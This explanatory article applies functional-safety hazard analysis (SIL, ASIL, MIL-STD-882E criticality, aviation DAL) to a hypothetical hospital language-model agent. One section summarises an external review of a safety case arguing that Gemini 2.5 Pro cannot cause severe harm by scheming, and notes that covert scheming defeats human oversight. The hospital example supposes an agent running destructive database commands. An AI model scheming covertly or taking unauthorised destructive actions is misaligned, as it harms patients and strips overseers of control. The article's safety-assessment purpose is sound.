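# Hazard analysis and integrity levels for AI agents that perform many kinds of task

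## What an integrity level is, and the problem of an agent with many tasks

An integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a function of a technical system, or to a safety requirement on that function. The grade sets how rigorously they must develop and verify the function, and it rises with the harm a failure could do. Functions in railway signalling, car brakes and chemical plant shutdown systems have integrity levels. Engineers determine the level through a hazard analysis, a study of how the system could hurt someone, which they normally begin before detailed design.

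Engineers developed these methods for machines with a fixed job. In the 2020s companies began to build software agents out of language models, and a single agent may both write letters and change medical records. It is unclear what integrity level such an agent should have, or whether an agent can have one at all.

### From a function to a level

The field of functional safety uses these grades. Its general standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. The commission's guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or ill health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety.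 Better insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Operators lift the cover to clean the blade, and an interlock has the function of stopping the blade when the cover opens, by cutting the motor and applying the brake. The failure is that the brake does not engage. The blade then keeps turning under an open cover, which is a hazard, meaning a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. If a hand is in the way, the harm may be a bruise or an amputation. Severity is how bad the harm would be, regardless of how likely it is. Analysts combine severity with how often operators lift the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month, to assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from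 1 to 4. The interlock gets SIL 2, which determines how rigorous the engineering has to be.

The analysts in this example know exactly what they are rating. The guide specifies that the brake must act once the cover has risen 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. IEC 61508 calls for requirements of this kind to be complete before design starts.

### The two jobs of a level

An integrity level is a grade of how much depends on a function, and it determines the work required as a result. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, drew this as a bow tie. Risk assessment on the left narrows to a single level, which fans out on the right into methods, techniques and management processes. The level, at the knot, is a convenience, since developers could in principle choose these directly from the results of the risk assessment.

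SIL 1 requires sound ordinary practice: a quality system, repeatable and documented processes, thorough verification, and independent assessment. Higher levels add further requirements. IEC 61508 also sets target failure rates. For a protective function that the plant needs no more than once a year, it allows one failure per 10 to 100 demands at SIL 1 and one per 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. For functions that act continuously, it allows 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

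Much of the criticism of integrity levels concerns this prescriptive side. Nobody can test software for long enough to show that it meets the stricter failure rates, so, as Redmill warned, following the SIL 3 process does not show that the resulting system is SIL 3. *Software SILs*, an article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter, goes further and finds no technical basis for linking the recommended software techniques to the target failure rates. The link is probably weaker still for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code.

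None of this affects the left-hand side, because how much depends on what an agent does is a separate question from how to make the agent dependable. A hospital can know that a great deal depends on a correct medication list without knowing what work would make a language model reliable enough to maintain one. The left-hand side also has to come first, because nobody can judge whether the work is sufficient without knowing how much depends on the agent.

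Standards differ on that question, and the same number can mean different things in two of them. Redmill compared three documents. IEC 61508 bases the level on how much risk the function must remove. A 1994 guideline for vehicle software bases it on how much control of the car the occupants would keep after a failure. A British defence standard starts from the severity of the possible accident and, where a second function guards against the same accident, also counts the chance that the first one fails. Car makers now use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL A to D), and aircraft makers use development assurance levels (DAL E to A), each with its own procedure.

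### Why a product has no level of its own

Suppliers like to advertise "a SIL 3 pump". Redmill thought the phrase misleading and potentially dangerous, because safety depends on the application. The same model of pump could feed a fountain or cool a reactor, and its failure would be more dangerous in the reactor.

Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, a page on which the automation company reproduces IEC's own explanations, likewise describes the level as a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that the supplier's phrase can legitimately mean that the component can support functions up to that level. This sets the highest level anyone may claim for a function that uses the component, but using the component is not enough for the function to achieve that level. Software also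 has no integrity level in isolation from the system it serves, according to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*.

Car makers follow the same logic when they put AI into a vehicle. Analysis under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, begins with an "item", which *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains as a vehicle-level function. Engineers derive safety requirements for the item, then allocate the relevant ones to the AI system inside it.

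### The black-box argument

If the level comes from the function, it should not matter what sort of machinery performs the function. Jens Braband of the rail company Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland drew this conclusion for AI in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They start from an ordinary control system, which takes in information from sensors and drives actuators on equipment. Its level depends on the consequences of its faulty behaviour, which occur outside the controller, in the equipment and to the people near it. The hazard analysis therefore already treats the controller as a black box, so Braband and Schäbe replace it with an AI system and leave the method for finding the level unchanged.

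The assessment of whether the box meets its level does change. A trained model can make errors even when its hardware works perfectly, and the probability of those errors has to fit within the failure allowance. In their worked example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, and they give half of that allowance to the hardware and half to the algorithm. This assessment belongs entirely to the prescriptive side of the bow tie.

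The argument is hard to fault as an account of where levels come from, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a level. Later work on AI has mostly taken the same approach. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes ISO and IEC guidelines that grade an AI system by its usage. The scale runs from A1, for a system that makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, for one that has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it. A separate technology class records whether engineers can develop and review the system with existing techniques. The paper's hydrogen monitor gets a D because it uses machine learning to help operators see where gas is spreading, while a conventional, independent shutdown system provides the protection.

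Other proposals apply the idea to language models and robots. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) rates each use of a language model by its impact and autonomy. Retrieving documents can be rated minimal risk and deciding control logic high risk, regardless of which model is used. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company draft on healthcare robots, sets out a profile of requirements for each task and asks whether a robot meets it. It rejects an overall benchmark score as the basis for certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says only that the most capable general-purpose models are safety-critical "in some deployment contexts".

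All of these approaches need somebody to say what the system will be used for, as Braband and Schäbe's list of examples shows. They write that a nursing robot that gives medicine and carries patients would surely need a SIL, as would an autonomous driving system. An assistance system normally would not, if a human can always override it. For speech recognition, face recognition and data processing, they answer that it depends on what is done with the result. They give a verdict only when the entry names a job rather than a technique. The analyst can treat the system as a black box, but has to know how its output will be used, because otherwise there are no particular consequences to grade.

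### Agents and open-ended functions

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation that the program can carry out on request, such as sending an email or looking up a record. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, and writes a request to use one of them. The program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

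The AI company Anthropic distinguishes agents, which direct their own steps, from what it calls workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence beforehand and the model carries out individual steps. Its *Building effective agents* recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers cannot predict how many steps a task will need or program a fixed sequence for it.

A trained model already differs from the machines for which engineers devised hazard analysis. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) contrasts ordinary automatic braking software, whose designer decides in advance how the car will respond to each sensor reading, with a trained model, which determines its response during use, after testing and certification. But the task in Lohn's example is fixed. The car has to stop in time, and an analyst can rate a failure to stop without knowing how the software reaches its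 decision.

A general-purpose agent may have an open-ended function, one whose tasks users set by instruction during use, so nobody can list them all beforehand. An agent that only reschedules appointments does not have such a function. It may take an unpredictable route to each new date, but its task is known and the black-box argument covers it. The problem arises when the function amounts to "do what the staff ask, with these tools".

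### The hospital agent

For example, a hospital might run a single language-model agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day. Staff type their requests in plain language.

| Task | Number per day | Main tool |
|---|---:|---|
| Draft letters and emails | 600 | Email |
| Change appointments | 200 | Calendar |
| Update medication lists | 150 | Patient records |
| Pay invoices | 45 | Payments |
| Carry out database maintenance | 5 | Command line |

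The command line is a text interface through which a program can run almost any operation on a computer, including deleting files. One model can use all five tools, so the model that writes the letters also has access to the records.

An analyst can work through the table one row at a time. When the agent updates a medication list, its function is to make the list match the doctor's order. A failure might be an entry of 50 mg where the order was for 5 mg. The hazard is a record that shows ten times the right dose, and harm occurs if a nurse relies on it. These are the same steps as in the blade example, and the analyst can follow them without knowing anything about neural networks. IEC's guide counts decision-support tools among safety-related systems where their errors affect safety. Paying an invoice twice, however, injures nobody, so a scale based on injury is of little use for rating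 it.

However, the rows only describe what the staff usually ask for, and the agent's design does not enforce them. The model that drafts letters also has command-line access, and it may open or change a patient's record to get a letter right. The stakes also vary within a row, since a letter might thank a donor or tell a patient when to stop taking a blood thinner. Staff may also ask for something that fits no row, such as merging two duplicate patient files.

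It is unclear which integrity level the hospital's agent should get. Most of its work is secretarial, with letters and appointments making up 800 of its 1,000 daily tasks. But it also does five maintenance jobs a day, and the worst harm it could do in those might put it in the same class as the equipment that hospitals check most carefully. Under the usual rule that the highest rating governs, its thank-you letters would then need the same rigour as the database. The hospital could try to rate each task separately, but a single model performs them all.

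## The automotive method: severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers determine a function's integrity level through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the procedure in part 3 of ISO 26262. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, and ISO has marked it for revision. HARA results in either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D or the label QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

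Hospital software doesn't have to follow a car standard, but HARA is useful here because it separates things that people tend to run together when they call a system "high risk". Analysts separately rate severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the system is in a position to cause it) and controllability (whether anyone could still avert it). Severity is fairly easy to rate for a language-model agent. Exposure and controllability are much harder, and the final integrity level depends heavily on both.

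### From the item to the safety goal

Analysts first define the item, which is the function under analysis. The definition covers what the item should do, its limits and its interfaces, but not how it will be built. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, states that an item needs at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. A language model alone would not meet this requirement, but the agent together with its tools comes close.

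The analysts then list malfunctions, using brainstorming, records of past faults or field studies, and pair each one with the operating situations where it could do harm. Each pair is a hazardous event, and the analysts rate these events. For example, drifting sideways in an empty car park and drifting sideways at 120 km/h are different hazardous events caused by the same malfunction.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the procedure to a system that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. They did this work for the US road safety agency. They identified five hazards and described 48 operating situations by speed, type of road, driver manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. In one hazardous event, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the system steers too little, the driver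 is not paying attention, and the car hits a rigid obstacle beside the road. They rated this event ASIL D, the highest level.

ISO 26262 requires analysts to give each hazard the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. They then write a safety goal for the hazard, which is a top-level requirement with the same ASIL. For example, a safety goal might be to prevent the system from steering so little that the car leaves its lane. More detailed requirements inherit the ASIL, although engineers can sometimes lower it by dividing the work between redundant parts (ASIL decomposition).

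*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that analysts rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. If the hospital's developers build a dose check into the agent, the check cannot lower the agent's rating, because the rating determines how good the check has to be.

HARA also covers only malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that the designers did not intend. This includes an agent entering the wrong dose, but arguably not an agent deleting the wrong patient's file because a clerk named the wrong patient, since that agent did what its designers intended. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) criticised the definition on similar grounds, because systems can interact dangerously even when each works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that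 arise without a malfunction.

### The ratings and the ASIL

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets out the classes as follows, with exposure given as a frequency.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
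| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

Severity measures only injury to people, including those outside the car. One way to rate it is with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries up to 6. An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6.

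Exposure is the likelihood of being in a particular situation. Lohn lists it simply as "likelihood", which could be misread as the likelihood of a failure. Someone who commutes by motorway has high exposure to motorway driving however reliable the steering is. Controllability concerns what the driver, passengers and bystanders can do once a failure has occurred.

A table converts the three ratings into an ASIL, and Schildbach reduces that table to a sum. If any rating is zero, the result is QM. Otherwise the analyst adds the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

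| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with E4 | B | C | D |
| S3 with E3, or S2 with E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 with E2, S2 with E3, or S1 with E4 | QM | A | B |
| S3 with E1, S2 with E2, or S1 with E3 | QM | QM | A |
| Any lower combination | QM | QM | QM |

Adding the classes works because they behave roughly like logarithms. At C1 no more than 1% of people fail to avert the harm, and at C2 no more than 10%, so one class corresponds to about a factor of ten. Adding classes therefore roughly multiplies probabilities. Severity has no natural scale of this kind, and the sum treats one step in severity as equal to one step in exposure or controllability.

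A deadly hazard can therefore receive a low level. Van Eikema Hommes describes a driver who leaves adaptive cruise control on along a tightly curved exit ramp, where the radar may stop detecting the car ahead. The collision is S3, but the situation is E2 and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1, so the result is QM. Another situation might still raise the level for the hazard as a whole.

### Rating the hospital agent

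If the hospital agent enters 50 mg for an order of 5 mg, and the drug can kill at that dose, the severity is S3. Updating medication lists makes up 15% of the agent's tasks and happens every day, so the exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends on controllability, which here means whether somebody notices the error before a nurse gives the drug.

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
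| Wrong dose, and a pharmacist reliably catches it | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Wrong dose, and a pharmacist usually catches it | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Wrong dose, and nobody can catch it | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Destructive database command, exposure by share of time | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Destructive database command, exposure by frequency | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Invoice paid twice | S0 | E4 | any | QM |

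The controllability classes allow a good deal of harm. If the agent entered one wrong dose every day, a pharmacist at the C1 limit would miss three or four a year, and one at the C2 limit would miss about 36.

The invoice is rated S0 whatever the amount, so it gets QM. Most letters are also S0, but one that tells a patient the wrong day to stop taking a blood thinner could be S3. The patient has little chance of spotting the mistake, so the error is probably C3.

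### Share of time or number of times

For the destructive command, suppose staff ask the agent to clear old entries from a database and it deletes current patient records instead. Doctors then have to treat people without knowing their allergies or medication, which can be fatal (S3). The command finishes before anyone can stop it, and we assume for now that nobody can restore the data in time (C3).

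*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that exposure can be a rate, such as once an hour, or a proportion of driving time. ISO 26262 has class limits for both. Measured by time, a situation is E4 if it takes up more than 10% of operating time, E3 if it takes up between 1% and 10%, and E2 if it takes up less than 1%. Becker and colleagues applied the 10% limit to highway driving.

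The agent does five maintenance jobs among its 1,000 daily tasks. If every task takes equally long, maintenance fills 0.5% of the agent's time, so exposure rated by duration is E2 and the command is ASIL B. Exposure rated by frequency is E4, because maintenance happens five times a day, and the same command is then ASIL D.

The B rating is also sensitive to task length. If maintenance jobs take a little more than twice as long as the agent's other tasks, their share of operating time passes 1% and the rating rises to E3 and ASIL C. At about 23 times as long, their share passes 10% and the rating is D on this basis too. A database job could easily take 23 times as long as writing a thank-you letter.

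The right measure of exposure depends on how the failure comes about. Share of time suits a fault that can occur at any moment, such as a wire breaking. The less time a car spends on motorways, the smaller the chance that the wire breaks there. Frequency suits a fault that is already present but has an effect only when the situation arises, such as a dead crash sensor, which does no harm until the airbag has to open.

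Software usually has faults of the latter kind. Schildbach explains that its errors mostly come from wrong requirements or mistakes in the code, and that it does not fail at random as hardware does. A language model has no hand-written rules to get wrong, and it may answer the same request differently on two occasions, but the request still triggers the failure, not the passing of time. An agent that tends to misread requests to clear old entries has five chances a day to do damage, however quickly it works. Frequency is therefore the better basis, and the command should be rated ASIL D.

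The frequency classes count situations per vehicle, so they can understate exposure when an agent runs as many copies. If the hospital divided the same work among 200 copies, each would do a maintenance job about once in 40 days. That is "a few times a year", or E2, so the rating would fall back to B even though the database still received five commands a day. An analyst should count all the commands that reach the database, not those each copy issues.

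Another reason to choose E4 is that the hazardous situation may be having a command line connected to the live database, rather than doing maintenance. The agent is in that situation all day, even while it writes letters, so its exposure is E4 on either basis. The lower rating depends on the agent using the command line only when someone asks for maintenance, and nothing in its design enforces this.

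Analysts can also lower the exposure rating, deliberately or not, by describing situations narrowly. If one medication update in ten concerns a drug that is deadly in overdose, these updates make up 1.5% of the agent's tasks, which is E3 by share of time. Adding "at night" or "while the pharmacist is away" to the description makes the share smaller still. The German automotive association VDA limits this freedom by publishing a catalogue of exposure ratings for common driving situations, based on statistics. A hospital would have to build its own catalogue from the agent's logs. One proposed alternative, the Quantitative Risk Norm, sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm instead of rating situations one by one.

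ISO 21448 comes closer to what an analyst of an agent needs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that the standard keeps exposure and adds occurrence, the probability of meeting conditions that trigger the hazardous behaviour. For the agent, occurrence would be how often staff send the kinds of request that the model handles badly. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 formally defines occurrence.

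### Whether people can step in

Developers often respond to an agent's high rating by pointing out that a human checks its work. In HARA this is a claim about controllability, and accepting it can lower the rating by two levels.

Car makers have faced the same question with partly automated cars, in which the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Becker and colleagues rated lane centering in such a car twice, and four of the five hazards rose from ASIL B with an attentive driver to ASIL D with an inattentive one. They knew of several reports of drivers not staying alert, despite instructions in owner's manuals to do so. They cited one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, and others in which drivers took around ten seconds to turn their attention back to the road. For cars that drive without relying on a human, they assumed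 C3 throughout.

The remaining hazard, steering too much, was rated D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to react. The hospital agent's errors also differ in how much time they leave to react. A wrong dose may sit in the record for hours before the next drug round, while a deletion takes effect at once.

A hospital policy that pharmacists must check every entry is like the instruction in the owner's manual. The rating should reflect what pharmacists will actually do after months of seeing mostly correct lists. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, and alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many. The paper gives no figures for either. If automation bias grows with trust, making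 the agent more accurate could make its remaining errors harder to control.

The volume of work is a simpler problem. A pharmacist who spent eight hours reviewing only the 150 lists would have just over three minutes for each. A reviewer responsible for all 1,000 tasks would have about 29 seconds for each in the same time.

Some errors are also invisible to the person checking. A driver can feel a car drifting out of its lane, but a mistaken entry of 50 mg looks normal if other patients take that dose of the same drug. Only a comparison with the doctor's order reveals the mistake. If the pharmacist sees the list but not the order, the rating is C3, however careful the pharmacist is. The rating is also C3 if the pharmacist checks the list against a summary in which the agent made the same mistake.

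ISO 26262 allows for "support from external measures", so a separate backup and an administrator on call could justify lowering the deletion's controllability rating to C2 or even C1, if they can restore the records before a patient comes to harm. The lower rating isn't justified if the agent can also reach the backups from its command line. Becker and colleagues similarly argue that a car's unintended swerve may get a lower ASIL when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because a driver whose brakes are at fault still has working steering to correct the swerve.

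Van Eikema Hommes argued that a controllability rating needs tests with a proper sample of users and the real interface, which rarely exists when analysts carry out HARA. Such tests are slow and expensive for vehicles, but a hospital could run a similar test fairly cheaply by planting wrong doses in a test copy of the records and counting how many the pharmacists catch. If they caught every one, about 300 planted errors would be enough to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99%, which is C1. About 30 would be enough for C2. The pharmacists should not know which entries are planted, and the test should resemble an ordinary working day, or it will measure how well they perform when they expect errors. Without such evidence, C3 is the safer assumption.

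### The three factors applied to a frontier model

*Lessons from External Review* applied severity, exposure and controllability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable AI models of 2025. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In it, the company argued that the model was unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The safety case did not include an assessment of criticality, which is how much rigour the possible harm calls for, so the reviewers made their own.

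The reviewers put severity in the highest class because the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which it had not defined precisely. The reviewers considered exposure substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, and higher if all of Google did. They found no basis for assuming high controllability, because scheming is covert by definition and the safety case did not describe human oversight in enough detail. They did not assign an ASIL, but they concluded that criticality was high and that a comparable profile in a car or an aircraft would call for the most stringent assurance.

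In HARA, analysts assume that the malfunction occurs and rate the resulting hazard. Evidence that it will not occur comes later. The analysis therefore assumes that the model schemes, even though DeepMind's whole argument was that it could not. If severity is S3 and exposure is E4, even C1 gives ASIL B, so the uncertainty about oversight affects only whether the rating is higher than B.

The reviewers stretched the meaning of exposure to cover how many people and systems the model could affect. In HARA, exposure is how often the system is in a hazardous situation. A model that acted once a year on a product with a billion users would have high exposure in their sense and low exposure in HARA's. Their reading still fills a gap, because HARA's severity scale stops at S3 and does not distinguish one death from a thousand.

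### The software's degree of control

*MIL-STD-882E*, the system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, assesses software by severity and how much control the software has, not by exposure or controllability. For hardware, it combines severity with the probability of an accident. It drops probability for software on the grounds that the chance of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Combining severity with the software's degree of control gives a software criticality index from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

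| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs something else to complete the command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
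| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing, while at index 4 they only have to do safety testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration also lists the control categories in its circular *AC 450.141-1* (2020).

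The categories describe software that controls hardware, so they fit the hospital agent only by analogy. A destructive command that nobody can stop counts as autonomous, and as catastrophic because it could cause a death. It gets index 1 whether the agent does maintenance five times a day or five times a year, so the dispute about exposure does not need to be settled.

The military standard rates the wrong dose differently from HARA. If one pharmacist checks the list in time, the agent counts as semi-autonomous, and the index is still 1. It moves to the less critical level of 2 only if there are several independent safeguards, such as a pharmacist, a separate dose-checking program and a nurse who compares the list with the order. In HARA, one reliable pharmacist is enough to lower the level from D to B. The military standard gives much less credit for a single human check, which seems wise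 where nobody has measured how well the check works.

Its categories can still be misleading. Van Eikema Hommes pointed out that semi-autonomous software is not always safer than fully autonomous software. Pilots have had dangerous moments when they lost track of what the automation was doing. It is also hard to show early in development that redundant safeguards are independent. Her most cautious recommendation was to rate software by severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does.

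### Whether experts agree on the ratings

The hospital ratings depend on many judgements that another analyst might make differently. Khastgir and colleagues tested how far professionals agree. They divided 12 people with experience in automotive safety assessment, eight of them functional safety specialists, into three groups of four. Each group rated the same two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, no steering wheel and no pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes unexpectedly.

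The groups rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The organisers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderators. The groups used their own judgement in the first two rounds and rules based on measurements in the last two. For example, the rules required a severity rating of S3 if a pod was moving at more than 16 km/h towards a pedestrian approaching at between 2 and 6 km/h. The rules for controllability used speed, braking power, distance and time to collision. Exposure had no rules because the researchers expected everyone to choose E4.

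| Round | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | Three different levels, from A to C | Three different levels, from QM to B |
| 2, no rules | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, with rules | Still up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

Without rules, one group of professionals thought that a pod hitting a pedestrian needed no ASIL, while the other two gave it ASIL C. The groups still disagreed when the rules were first introduced. By the last round all three gave the braking event ASIL A, but this agreement was partly accidental. One group had rated its severity S2 and the others S1, so they must also have differed on exposure or controllability to reach the same level.

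The researchers had expected exposure to be constant, but for the collision it varied more than severity or controllability. Disagreement about controllability grew after the groups received the rules. The groups had started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard. The researchers had also shortened the rules for the workshop and left out details such as the type of collision, so the participants supplied their own. Two of the three groups still thought the rules made the process more objective.

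Agreement would not have shown that the rules were right either, because the organisers had told the participants not to question them. Under the rules, in one set of conditions, a pod moving at less than 11 km/h counts as harder to control than one moving at 11 to 16 km/h, which is hard to explain.

The experiment was small, with three groups and two events. It had no comparison group that continued without rules, so any improvement in the last round could have come from practice. The experiment is better evidence that experts disagree than that rules help. The researchers also note that higher levels cost more to develop and that the industry prefers lower ones, so financial pressure may push ratings down.

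The researchers planned to add rules for exposure, worked examples and more context, and suggested that fixed rules could eventually let software do part of the analysis. Rules for the hospital agent would first have to specify what analysts should assume. Two analysts who disagree about whether the pharmacist can see the doctor's order will assign different levels to the wrong dose, even if they apply the same table correctly.

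## The aviation method: failure conditions and assurance levels

Aircraft makers use a procedure called functional hazard assessment (FHA), which rates a failure only by how severe its effect would be. That severity determines the function's development assurance level (DAL), from E (lowest) to A (highest). Car makers also rate exposure and controllability. In the aviation method, exposure plays almost no part, and the crew's ability to cope counts as part of the severity.

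The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to show that dangerous failures are suitably rare. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to do this. The circular defines the classes of failure and refers manufacturers to an industry guide, ARP4761, for the detailed procedure. The engineering society SAE International revised that guide as ARP4761A in December 2023.

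### From functions to failure conditions

Analysts begin an FHA early in the design by listing the aircraft's functions. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* explains that the revised guide splits the work between two levels. Analysts first assess the functions of the whole aircraft, such as slowing down on the ground, and then those of each system, such as the wheel brakes.

Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*, demonstrated the procedure for NASA on an imaginary electric air taxi with a pilot and up to four passengers. Six people reviewed more than twenty documents and met several times before settling on four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. They then divided these further, so that navigating, for example, includes planning a path, which includes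 replanning it in flight.

Analysts consider whether each function could stop completely, work only in part, work wrongly, or start when nobody wants it to. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guide to a closely related procedure, adds bad timing and human error to this list. It also includes hazards that arise when the function works normally, which HARA leaves out. The procedure would therefore cover an agent that correctly carries out a clerk's mistaken request.

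A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and on the people aboard or nearby. Analysts describe the effect separately for each phase of flight in which it differs, and consider whether the crew would know about the failure. They then assign the condition to one of five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

Wasson and colleagues divided the air taxi's flight into eight phases. Two of these are the transitions between hovering and flying forward, when the aircraft is unstable. An air taxi with wings might glide to a landing if it lost propulsion in forward flight, but the team classed the same loss during a transition as catastrophic.

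### The same failure in four contexts

The Ministry of Defence gives an example based on ARP4761, in which an aircraft on the ground loses all ability to brake.

| Phase | Crew has no warning | Crew knows |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Catastrophic: the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Hazardous: the crew chooses a more suitable airport, alerts the emergency services and prepares the passengers |
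| Taxiing | Major: the aircraft hits a building, vehicle or other aircraft at low speed | No safety effect: the crew steers clear of obstacles |

The ministry's data sheet labels all four cases "unannunciated", meaning without warning. This is apparently a mistake, because in two of them the crew knows about the failure and responds to it.

The loss of braking is the same in all four cases, but the class ranges from the highest to the lowest because of differences in the aircraft's speed and whether the crew is warned. A warning lowers the failure by two classes during taxiing but only one during landing, because the crew still has to stop a fast aircraft without brakes.

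### The five classes and what follows from them

The FAA defines the classes and sets a probability target for each. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists the matching levels from DO-178C, the aviation software standard.

| Class | Effect | DAL | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ |
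| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | D | 10⁻³ |
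| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E | No target |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde and later developed into a general requirement. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one severe accident per ten million flight hours for all system failures combined. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

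The targets apply only to causes that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that wear out. For mistakes in requirements, design or code, the FAA relies on disciplined development, which must be more rigorous when the effect is more severe. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. The largest step is between D and C, so a manufacturer saves far more work by showing that a failure is minor rather than major than by showing that it is hazardous rather than catastrophic. However, the upper levels differ by more than the number of objectives, because the tests also become stricter. Tests must run every statement at level C and every outcome of every decision at B. At A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

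With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. Several failures count as a single failure if engineers cannot show that they are independent.

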